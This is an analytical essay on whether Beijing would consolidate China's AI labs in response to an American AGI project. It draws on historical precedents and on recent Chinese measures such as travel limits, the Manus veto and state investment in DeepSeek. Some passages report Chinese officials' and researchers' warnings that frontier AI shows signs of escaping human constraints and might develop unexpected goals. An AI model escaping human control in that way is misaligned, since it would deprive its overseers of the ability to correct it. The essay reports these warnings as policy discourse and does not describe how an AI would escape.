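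American analysts at ChinaTalk have gone further than Chinese writers in imagining a state takeover of a lab. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast from July 2026, they discussed a scenario in which a Chinese lab builds a model with exceptional hacking abilities and the state partly nationalizes the lab, keeps the full model for its own use and lets the company release only a weakened version. Three of them gave this a 15 percent chance. They also asked AI models for estimates. The estimate from Moonshot's Kimi was 45 percent, but it is not evidence of how likely the scenario is.

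Irene Zhang's scenario starts from a Chinese breakthrough, not an American project. She thought Beijing could take one lab out of the market because the others would soon catch up. This would nationalize one lab without consolidating the others, and it would work only if the remaining labs stayed separate. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria objected that the government would first have to learn how good the model was and believe it, and would then have to reverse everything Xi had just said about openness.

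### Does Beijing think AGI is near and decisive?

In early 2025 the evidence suggested that China was not racing to AGI. ChinaTalk presented both sides in an imaginary debate between a believer, who held that China was racing, and a skeptic. The believer had some good evidence. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, had just written in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and had called the technology a commanding height in great-power competition. Xi and Premier Li Qiang had both met DeepSeek's founder. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years.

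The skeptic answered that the Bank of China's trillion yuan also covered robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. When the industry ministry funded work on "AGI", it listed the subject next to the metaverse and asked for data centers with 1,024 GPUs, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but had scattered them across many small clusters. The skeptic argued that anyone convinced AGI was imminent would have tried to concentrate them.

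ChinaTalk declared the skeptic the winner, at least about the government. The skeptic's best argument is the comparison of clusters, but it assumes that a government serious about AGI would pursue it the American way, with ever larger language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, found that China's leading state-funded institutes were also exploring other routes to AGI, including giving AI systems a body. An earlier Georgetown report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), examined Chinese doubts that language models would lead to general AI. Small clusters might therefore reflect a different approach to AGI, though they are still hard to reconcile with a belief that language models were about to reach it.

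Many Chinese writers also mean something less dramatic by AGI than Aschenbrenner does. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a newspaper dialogue looking back on 2025, the prominent Chinese AI safety researcher Zeng Yi defined AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has a wide range of uses. He instead feared superintelligence, which he said would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive, and might escape control if its goals differed even slightly from human values. An official who shared these definitions could be enthusiastic about AGI without believing that it would settle the rivalry with the United States.

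Xi also spoke of AI as a tool in his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. The full text in *Qiushi* (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*) does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Xi said that AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity and always remain under human control. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. But he spent more of the speech on open source, economic growth and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years. He also praised an environment in which organizations of all kinds thrive together. This praise is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge the labs, although he would have been very unlikely to announce one to foreign guests.

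The ChinaTalk analysts thought the speech treated AI as a normal technology like the internet, one that a country should spread as widely as possible while maintaining good cybersecurity. Lily Ottinger took it as a promise to Chinese labs that no crackdown was coming, while Zakaria took it as a warning to them not to stop releasing open models. Jordan Schneider compared the speech to Xi's praise of economic openness at Davos in 2017, weeks before China put economic pressure on South Korea. He thought a frightening enough model could quickly change Beijing's attitude.

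Zhang noticed that Xi had ended with a line from the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of a court debate in 81 BC that was partly about state monopolies. In *谈人工智能，习近平用了一句中国古语*, China News Service explained the line as advice to change policies as circumstances change. Xi probably meant only that and wasn't hinting at nationalizing AI.

Official language about losing control of AI grew stronger in the fall, though not in every ministry. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Chen put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, 2026). But by early October, Beijing had issued a safety framework that warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI (Thorbecke, *What happens when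 Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

The largest change came on November 16, in a *Qiushi* essay titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* and signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the process Aschenbrenner predicted, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

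Sheehan's assessment seems right, but it is a judgment about the warning's wording and where it appeared. The warning is one sentence in a long essay on global governance. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and others may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the passage was not a mistake, because *Qiushi*'s website repeated it word for word on November 27, a week after Trump's summit with Xi in Shenzhen.

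Between early 2025 and late 2026, the idea that AI might soon improve itself and escape human control spread from Chinese safety researchers to the party's own journal. Chinese companies have also changed their tone. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to him to have come to believe in AGI, but not yet in superintelligence.

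Views on whether AGI would be decisive have not changed in the same way. Qing Yuan argued that the risks of an intelligence explosion cross borders and that no country can manage them alone, and did not claim that the first country to reach one would dominate the rest. The essay criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and for turning AI into a weapon, and recommends that governments build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It proposes neither a slowdown nor a Chinese project. Beijing would have reason to recommend cooperation even if it were racing in secret. But the journal's readers are mostly Chinese officials, so it would be a good place to prepare them for a race, and Qing Yuan did not use it that way.

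If Chinese leaders accept Qing Yuan's warning, they might seek an agreement with Washington. On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although the Chinese record of their meeting gives few details. Chinese leaders might also tighten their hold on the Chinese labs, for fear of what those labs' own models could do. They could have that fear whether or not the US started an AGI project.

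## How China and others answered earlier American programs

Beijing's reactions to earlier American programs are a better guide than public statements to what it would do about an American AGI project. The closest precedent is the 863 Program, a research effort that China approved three years after Ronald Reagan proposed to shield the United States from nuclear missiles.

### Star Wars and the 863 Program

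Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to develop weapons that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight, on March 23, 1983. Critics called it "Star Wars" because many of the weapons would have been in space. The Pentagon ran the program through a single organization and spent about $30 billion on it over a decade, mostly on contracts.

Reagan did not mention China in the speech. Beijing at first criticized SDI for extending the arms race into space, according to *美国"星球大战"计划与中国国防战略的转型* (Zhan 2024). Officials and scientists meanwhile argued in private about what to do. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis 2009), a history of China's space program, describes one camp that wanted China to have its own high-technology program and another that wanted to keep to modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. Neither camp won for almost three years,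 so policy did not change during that time.

Four scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, broke the deadlock by going around the bureaucracy. They were veterans of China's nuclear weapons and satellite programs. On March 3, 1986, they sent a proposal to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, through Deng's son-in-law, who had once shared an office with Wang Daheng. They argued that China could not buy real high technology abroad and that a country that started late might never recover, as the journalist 刘 (2019) recounts in *863计划*. In the cover letter, they cited the "Star Wars Plan" and the reactions it would cause in every other country.

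Deng replied two days later that the matter was very important and must not wait. He told Premier Zhao Ziyang to gather experts and work out a plan. About 200 experts worked on it over the following months, and some wanted a military program. Deng settled the dispute on April 6 by ruling that the technology should have both military and civilian uses, with civilian uses first.

The Politburo's Standing Committee approved the plan in October, and the government issued it in November with a budget of 10 billion yuan. The scientists were stunned by the amount. When officials had earlier asked Wang Ganchang how much he needed, he had suggested 10 million yuan according to Kulacki and Lewis, or 200 million a year according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). The final sum was about half of China's defense budget for 1986. Spread evenly over the 15 or so years the planners expected the work to take, it came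 to some 670 million yuan a year, or roughly 3 percent of that defense budget.

The money covered 15 topics in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Some lists have "defense technology" in place of lasers. Biotechnology received nearly a third of the funding and information technology about a quarter, according to *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019).

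### How much of it was a reply to Reagan?

The cover letter is strong evidence that SDI mattered to the people who proposed the 863 Program, but weaker evidence that SDI caused the program, because Zhao was already planning something similar. Gewirtz uses leaked documents from Zhao's time in office to show that Zhao had been working since 1983 on a Chinese answer to what he called the "New Technological Revolution". Zhao was partly inspired by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, who had visited China two months before Reagan's speech. Toffler's book *The Third Wave* suggested that a poor country might skip much of the industrial age, and Zhao set up two high-level groups to study how China could do so.

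The four scientists opened their proposal with Zhao's New Technological Revolution and mentioned technology programs on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Western Europe and Japan had recently announced plans too. Party historians later obscured Zhao's role because he fell from power in 1989 for opposing martial law. Many accounts quote an edited version of Deng's note that omits Zhao's name, which makes the decision to start the program look more sudden than it was.

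SDI probably gave the advocates of a high-technology program their most urgent argument and may have made the program larger, but China would likely have had some such program without it. The speech alone did not lead Beijing to act, since the debate it started had no result until four well-connected men reached Deng.

The 863 Program did not copy SDI's form. China had closed its own missile-defense program in 1982, and the new program did not revive it as a whole, although work on lasers continued. Expert groups drawn from different institutions ran the research. *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* (Du 2019) describes both competition and cooperation among them, though Du once led the laser group and so had reason to present its management favorably. Zhao contrasted the program with the Mao-era bomb project, when "everyone could just focus on the two bombs". Nobody in 1986 knew which technologies would matter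 most, so he wanted an organization that was "horizontal, not vertical".

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*, concluded that China had responded to the motives it saw behind SDI and not to specific American weapons. Some Chinese scientists believed missile defense was a cover for a drive to keep American technology ahead. The Union campaigned against missile defense and had an interest in showing that it provoked other countries, but the seven fields support its conclusion, because a country worried mainly about interceptors would not have put biotechnology first.

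The program also led to work on genetic engineering and a space station, which an American analyst in 1983 would hardly have predicted as China's response to Reagan's missile defense speech. Its space committee proposed the station in 1987, but opponents held up the plan for five years. China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003.

France responded to SDI similarly. In 1985 it proposed Eureka, a European program in which companies and institutes from several countries worked together on mostly civilian research. Neither response to SDI put a country's laboratories under one director.

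### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet bomb project, the usual analogy for a Chinese merger, is the clearest case of a government copying an American program. But Soviet physicists were interested in the bomb before the Manhattan Project existed. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in July 1940 (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, 2025). The physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive uranium. The work largely stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941.

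Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, wanted Soviet nuclear research to resume. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the American research had become secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, according to The New York Review of Books, warning that once another country had the bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov*.

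Chinese analysts might draw a similar inference if American AGI researchers stopped publishing, but Flyorov's experience shows that a correct inference may not lead to action. He failed to persuade his colleagues or the officials he approached, even though the Soviet government by then had much better evidence than missing articles. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London had passed on a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within about three years. The historian David Holloway explained in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviets did not act on the report because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that it was a trap.

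Stalin restarted Soviet atomic research on September 28, 1942, after further intelligence arrived, including reports of German work. His wartime cabinet, the State Defense Committee, issued decree No. 2352 (1942), which ordered a special laboratory and a report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The laboratory had only about 100 staff in 1944. In May 1945, its leaders were asking for just 400 more people, although Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years.

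Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria with authority over everything from uranium mining to the finished weapon. Only two of its nine members were scientists. The order gave the committee ten days to recommend which institutes, design offices and factories to transfer to a new directorate, and barred outsiders from asking about the directorate's work. The Soviet Union thus fully consolidated its bomb project, which had more than 600,000 people working on it by 1951, many of them in mines.

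The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb program in detail. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, call the design bureau founded at Sarov in April 1946 the Soviet analog of Los Alamos. The Soviet project's leaders decided to copy the American bombs as closely as possible from stolen descriptions, and they tested the first copy in August 1949.

Stalin therefore knew about the Manhattan Project for years and answered it with a small laboratory. He started a crash program only after the bomb had worked. This fits Gwern's prediction that an American success, rather than the announcement of a project, would alarm Beijing. The end of the war in Europe could also explain the timing, because it freed people and factories that the Soviet Union could not have spared earlier. But the request of May 1945 was modest even though Germany had already been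 defeated, which suggests that Hiroshima was the main cause.

The case is a poor guide to what China would do with private companies, because the Soviet state already owned every laboratory and factory it needed. Stalin also had a finished design to copy and one specific weapon to build. China would be in a similar position if it had stolen a working American AGI. If it knew only that Washington had funded a project, it would be closer to where Zhao was in 1986, unsure which line of research to back.

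### The American AI reports and China's 2017 plan

In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on preparing for the future of AI and a strategic plan for federal AI research. Nine months later, China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese plan may have been a reply to the American documents. Its introduction says that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security and were rushing out policies of their own. It does not single out the United States, but the American documents were the most prominent examples of such policies.

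But Chinese policy was already moving in this direction. The State Council listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" program in July 2015, and several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the American reports. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had also begun studying a national strategy under the name "AI 2.0".

AlphaGo is another rival cause. In March 2016 this program, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Many experts had expected it to take another decade for a computer to win such a match. Two professors who had advised Beijing on AI told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had deeply impressed Chinese politicians. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, although by then officials must have nearly finished the plan.

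AlphaGo probably explains more of China's urgency than the White House reports do, though the reports gave Chinese planners a model and a useful argument. Neither was a large government program, since the reports came with no major new funding and AlphaGo belonged to a private company. If a private company's system alarmed Chinese leaders more than a government strategy did, that supports the view that China reacts to what American AI can do, whoever owns it.

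Beijing's response left its AI companies separate. In November 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" and gave each member a specialty: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. The companies continued to compete, often in one another's specialties. Gewirtz sees the 2017 plan as a descendant of Zhao's policies in the 1980s, which had a similarly long horizon and the same hope that new technology would lift the whole economy.

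### The chip controls and the 2023 commission

The American export controls of October 7, 2022 were a direct attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Five months later, the Communist Party announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, ranked above the ministries, to direct national science policy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang later emerged as its head. The science ministry became the commission's working office and lost several routine duties to other ministries.

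The link is unusually well documented. When the government explained the related reorganization to the legislature in March 2023, it cited international technological competition and "external containment and suppression" as reasons for changing how the state ran science. It did not name the chip controls. Chinese officials use such language about many American measures, including the sanctions on the telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, but the controls were the largest recent example.

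The controls were probably not the only reason for the March reorganization. Xi was already centralizing science policy in September 2022, a month before the controls, when he chaired a meeting that approved a "new whole-nation system" for mobilizing resources behind critical technologies. The reorganization also created new party bodies for finance and for social organizations, neither of which had much to do with chips. Xi had been moving power from the government to the party for a decade, and the changes to science policy may have been part of that effort.

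The controls most likely strengthened and sped up a change that was already under way. The new commission was a different kind of measure from the controls. Washington had restricted sales, and Beijing responded by improving its ability to coordinate research and replace what it could no longer buy. The commission might one day help organize a merger of AI labs, but its creation merged only some of the government's responsibilities.

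### Two quantum labs change hands

Large Chinese technology companies have already given advanced laboratories or their equipment to public institutions. In November 2023, Alibaba closed its quantum-computing laboratory, laid off about 30 people and donated the equipment to Zhejiang University. In January 2024, Baidu donated its own quantum laboratory to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, a research institute backed by the city government.

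The American program most likely to have provoked the transfer of Chinese quantum laboratories to the public sector was the National Quantum Initiative, which Congress created in December 2018 and authorized to spend about $1.2 billion over five years. This explanation is unconvincing. The initiative left IBM's and Google's quantum laboratories in private hands, so China would not have been copying it by moving its own. The transfer also came five years later, a long delay for a response, and China's state had been investing heavily in quantum research since well before 2018.

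Cost-cutting explains the timing better. Useful quantum computers were still years away, and the laboratories needed expensive equipment and specialists while earning almost nothing. Alibaba was splitting into separate businesses in 2023 and looking for savings, and both companies were investing in generative AI. American policy may have contributed indirectly. Less than two weeks before news of the closure, Alibaba had canceled a plan to spin off its cloud business, blaming the tightened chip controls.

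State pressure is harder to rule out, because a quiet instruction from an official would leave no public trace. The timing looks suspicious, since both companies donated their quantum laboratories to public bodies within about two months. But each chose a recipient in its home city, Hangzhou for Alibaba and Beijing for Baidu. A government trying to consolidate quantum research would probably have sent both laboratories to the same place, and the leading public center is in Hefei. On the available evidence, the best explanation is that the companies were cutting costs and a strong public sector gave them somewhere to send the equipment.

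The case is of limited use for predicting what would happen to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because Alibaba and Baidu gave away labs they no longer wanted to pay for. The AI labs have customers and investors, and their owners would be much less willing to part with them.

### What the cases can support

| American move | What followed | Interval | Evidence of a link | Main rival cause | Same form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
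| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Soviet Special Committee, August 1945 | Two weeks after Hiroshima | Spy reports; copied bomb design | End of the war in Europe | Largely |
| SDI, March 1983 | 863 Program, November 1986 | 3 years 8 months | Scientists' cover letter to Deng | Zhao's technology policy | No |
| White House AI reports, October 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 9 months | General reference to other countries' plans | AlphaGo; earlier Chinese plans | Partly, as a strategy document |
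| Chip controls, October 2022 | Central Science and Technology Commission, March 2023 | 5 months | Official reference to "containment" | Xi's centralization of power | No |
| National Quantum Initiative, December 2018 | Two private labs pass to public bodies, 2023–24 | About 5 years | None public | Cost-cutting | No |

These cases cannot show how often American programs provoke foreign ones, because this section includes only cases where a response followed an American move. Even five randomly chosen cases would prove little. If all five showed a response, the true rate could still be as low as 55 percent, because at that rate all five would still show a response about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

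There are many American programs that China did not match. China started recruiting astronauts in 1970, while Americans were landing on the moon, but Mao disbanded the group the following year amid political turmoil and a shortage of money. In 1978, Deng canceled what was left and said that China "should not participate in the space race", Kulacki and Lewis report. China responded to the Human Genome Project, a largely American effort to read all human DNA, by joining it.

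The cases are more useful as evidence of how a response happens. In both 1942 and 1986, scientists who had their own reasons for wanting a program cited foreign activity to argue for it, and neither government acted because of the foreign program alone. Chinese AI researchers who wanted more chips could likewise cite an American AGI project, but they would have less reason to ask for a merger in which they might lose their independence.

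The record also offers little evidence that China copies the structure of American efforts it fears. Beijing merged no companies in any of the four Chinese cases, but Washington had not merged any either. SDI spread its contracts across many firms, the AI reports did not reorganize the industry, and export controls are not a project. None of these cases therefore tests what Beijing would do if the United States put its leading labs under one director.

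## What China has done with its labs, and whether it would merge them

Since late 2024, Beijing has restricted AI researchers' travel, blocked the sale of a Chinese-founded company to Meta, put state money into DeepSeek and drafted export controls on AI technology. It has not announced a merger of any of its leading labs. The US has no AGI project yet, so one can't have caused these measures, but less drastic American actions might have.

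### Travel limits on AI researchers

The travel limits grew in stages. In March 2025, Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported on May 26, 2026, that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before any trip abroad. Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their trips, according to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. In late September, officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays (Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, relaying Bloomberg).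 Nuclear scientists, key university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies have faced similar limits for years.

Newtalk describes a regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), as the legal basis for the later tightening. The regulation took effect on September 15, months after officials began requiring approvals, and is narrower than those approvals. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export controls or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It caps other kinds of exit ban at three years but sets no maximum for this one. Officials can withhold their reasons from the person concerned if giving them might affect national security.

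The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, note that the regulation adds no general requirement for approval to leave China. A DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule therefore seems to need permission under some separate arrangement. The regulation matters more for people officials suspect of taking technology abroad. In March 2026, Chinese authorities had reportedly stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving the country. CISTEC, a Japanese center for export-control information, thinks Article 4 now provides a clear legal basis for such bans.

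Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives the rules' official purpose as protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which could cover almost anything. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly Beijing meant to use the rules (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

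Travel limits most resemble conditional permission, the second degree on the five-degree scale of state control. A DeepSeek researcher who needs a permit to attend a conference in Singapore still works on whatever the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, decides to build. The fit is imperfect because travel limits apply to people, while the scale concerns companies and models.

Fear of losing people and secrets explains the travel limits better than any American step toward state control. The first advice came soon after DeepSeek became world-famous, and the stricter rules followed the dispute over Manus. Washington's fight with Anthropic in early 2026 gave Beijing no obvious reason to worry about a chip executive's family travel. The limits could make it easier to merge the labs later, because researchers who disliked the new management would find it harder to leave for jobs in the US, but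 nothing suggests that officials had this in mind.

### The Manus veto

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A Chinese team founded the company, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

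The NDRC used the 2021 Foreign Investment Security Review Measures. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes this was probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to block a foreign takeover in AI. The measures require a filing when a foreign investor would gain control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, and control includes material influence over a company's staff, finances or technology. A full review can take 105 business days, or longer in special circumstances, and officials can clear the deal, attach conditions or forbid it.

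The NDRC announced its decision in one line and gave no reason beyond "laws and regulations" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, inferred that regulators were concerned because Manus had developed its algorithms largely in China and held data connected to China, and that they probably saw its move to Singapore as an attempt to escape their authority. They may also have objected to strengthening a large American company at China's expense. The state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian described international AI competition as entering a "white-hot stage", but wrote in its headline that the veto did not stop AI companies from going abroad. An NDRC spokesman denied that the agency had ever told technology firms to refuse foreign money (Deng, *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*).

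The veto was conditional permission applied to a sale. Beijing decided who could own Manus without taking a share in it.

Zhou compares the Chinese measures to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies and gained much wider powers in 2018. If Beijing copied anything from the United States, it was this investment screening, which has nothing to do with an AGI project. The case also supports the view that Beijing cares more about American capability than about who owns it, because the buyer was a private company with no part in any government AI program.

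### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own and became the largest backer, according to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper. There had been speculation that the state's chip investment fund would lead the round. The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan and kept its voting rights. The other outside investors gave theirs up, but Sun (2026) reports that they got preferential financial information and priority in later rounds.

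Company records from July show that the state fund holds about 0.28 percent (Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026)). That fits the reported price, since paying 1 billion yuan for 0.28 percent values the whole company at about 357 billion yuan, or roughly $50 billion. The holding counts as part-ownership, the fourth degree of state control, but the fund can't decide anything with 0.28 percent of the votes unless its contract includes special rights.

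Beijing needed no special legal power for this, since the fund bought shares. DeepSeek did not seem eager for the state's money. On a podcast in July, the ChinaTalk analyst Irene Zhang doubted that DeepSeek had accepted a role as national champion. She said many state funds would have been glad to invest, and DeepSeek had taken far less from them than it could have. The second round in October weakened her point, because state-owned investors supplied about 28 billion yuan. By then, according to Fortune (2026), Liang had told investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models while it pursued AGI.

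The Decoder noted that figures for the first round had been circulating since April, so President Trump's remarks in June about public stakes in American AI companies did not prompt it.

### Similar shareholdings, different strategies

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026) that American and Chinese state shareholdings look alike but serve different purposes. She says American politicians as far apart as Trump and Bernie Sanders want public stakes mainly so that ordinary citizens can share in the wealth from AI. She warns that a government that owns part of a lab may hesitate to regulate it and may feel obliged to rescue it if it fails.

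In her view, Beijing manages its technology sector roughly as a large online platform manages the businesses that use it. The government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates their dealings with one another, and then makes it hard for them to leave. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call this "platform state capitalism". The national AI fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the state's chip fund. It invests across the industry, from chip design to applications, to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

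DeepSeek is useful to such a strategy, which involves no dividend for Chinese citizens, because developers around the world build on its open models. If those models run well on Chinese chips, more people will want the chips. DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei on its V4 models, reportedly adapting them to run on Huawei's Ascend processors.

Angela Zhang wrote before the terms of the deal were known, and her argument explains why the fund would want a stake in DeepSeek better than it explains what a 0.28 percent stake would accomplish. DeepSeek adapted V4 for Huawei's chips before the fund invested, so either Beijing had other ways to encourage that work or Liang had his own commercial reasons for it. Her theory fits the travel limits and the Manus veto better, since both made it harder to take technology out of China. It also gives Beijing a reason to keep the labs separate, because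 a platform needs many firms competing on it, and merging them would destroy the platform that, in her theory, the government manages.

### Restricting foreign access to Chinese models

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Regulators were also discussing whether to bar the public release of some powerful future models. The plan had no published legal text. It would have been a fairly strong form of conditional permission, and it would have fit awkwardly with Xi Jinping's endorsement of open-source AI ten days later.

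A milder version appeared on October 16, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology that companies have already published in open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. On the scale, this is again conditional permission, because a lab would need a license for certain exports but could still build what it wanted.

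The draft would also strengthen the travel regulation. Article 4 allows exit bans for people who violate export controls, so each technology Beijing adds to the controlled list increases the number of engineers who could face one.

Of all the Chinese measures since 2024, the July plan looks most like a reply to Washington. The US Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline on June 12, and the Reuters report came 25 days later. Chinese officials could have concluded that if Washington decides who may use American models, Beijing should decide who may use Chinese ones. But the American directive was a reaction to what the models could do, and Chinese officials had their own reason to worry about powerful hacking tools once Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Both explanations fit the timing about equally well. To tell them apart, we would need to know what China would have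 done if Mythos had appeared and Washington had done nothing, and we can't observe that.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, does not explain the October draft very well either. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September, and the New Indian Express noted that China and the United States had each accused the other of stealing the capabilities of AI models. Distilling a model only requires sending it many questions and recording the answers. The Chinese draft does not prevent this because it does not cover access through programming interfaces. It is better suited to keeping methods and unpublished models inside China.

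But distillation has caused the labs trouble at home. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that China's internet regulator was checking in September whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. That would be a data security issue, which Beijing would have reason to investigate regardless of how Washington organized its own labs.

### How much of this was a response to Washington?

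American policy helped create the conditions for most of these measures. Chip controls made computing power scarce and expensive, which pushed DeepSeek toward outside investors. American companies had the money to buy Manus and recruit Chinese researchers. Without the chip controls and American firms' interest in Chinese talent, Beijing would probably have done less.

There is little evidence, though, that these measures were a response to American state control of AI labs. The advice against travel dates from March 2025, eleven months before the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic. The Manus veto followed a private purchase. State investment in DeepSeek came through a fund that Beijing had set up more than a year before Trump spoke about public stakes. Only the restrictions on models resemble an American measure in both timing and form.

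The Chinese measures also do little to direct the labs' research. They mostly stop people, companies and technology from leaving the country. None of them requires DeepSeek to train particular models or share chips with Moonshot. The travel limits are compatible with plans for a national AGI project, since the government would want to keep its researchers at home, but a government that only feared poaching would impose them too.

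### What a merger would gain

The best argument for merging the labs is that China is short of computing power. If four labs with equal numbers of chips pooled them for one training run, that run would have four times the computing power of a run of the same length at any one of the labs.

How much this is worth depends on how fast training runs grow anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then pooling n equal labs is worth

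t = ln(n) / ln(g)

years of growth. With four labs and growth of 4.5-fold, that comes to 1.386/1.504, or 0.92 years, which is about eleven months. The answer changes only modestly with the rate: twelve months at fourfold growth and ten at fivefold.

The merged lab would gain those eleven months only once, because Beijing would have no more labs to merge. Afterward, its computing power would still grow only as fast as chip supplies allowed. If the reorganization took six months, more than half the gain would be lost before the first joint run began.

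The gain could be smaller than estimated. Labs differ in size, and if the biggest already had half the chips, a merger would only double its computing power, a gain of five and a half months. Some chips would also be hard to combine, since Yu describes a Chinese industry that uses both imported and domestic processors, in data center clusters spread from Guizhou in the southwest to Inner Mongolia in the north. If a quarter of the pooled chips couldn't be used in the joint run, that alone would lower the estimate to about nine months.

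A merger would be more attractive if Chinese training runs grew more slowly. If export controls held their growth to 2.5-fold a year, the same four-way merger would equal 18 months of growth. Tighter American chip controls could therefore do more to encourage a Chinese merger than an American AGI project would, unless the project took chips that Chinese labs would otherwise have bought.

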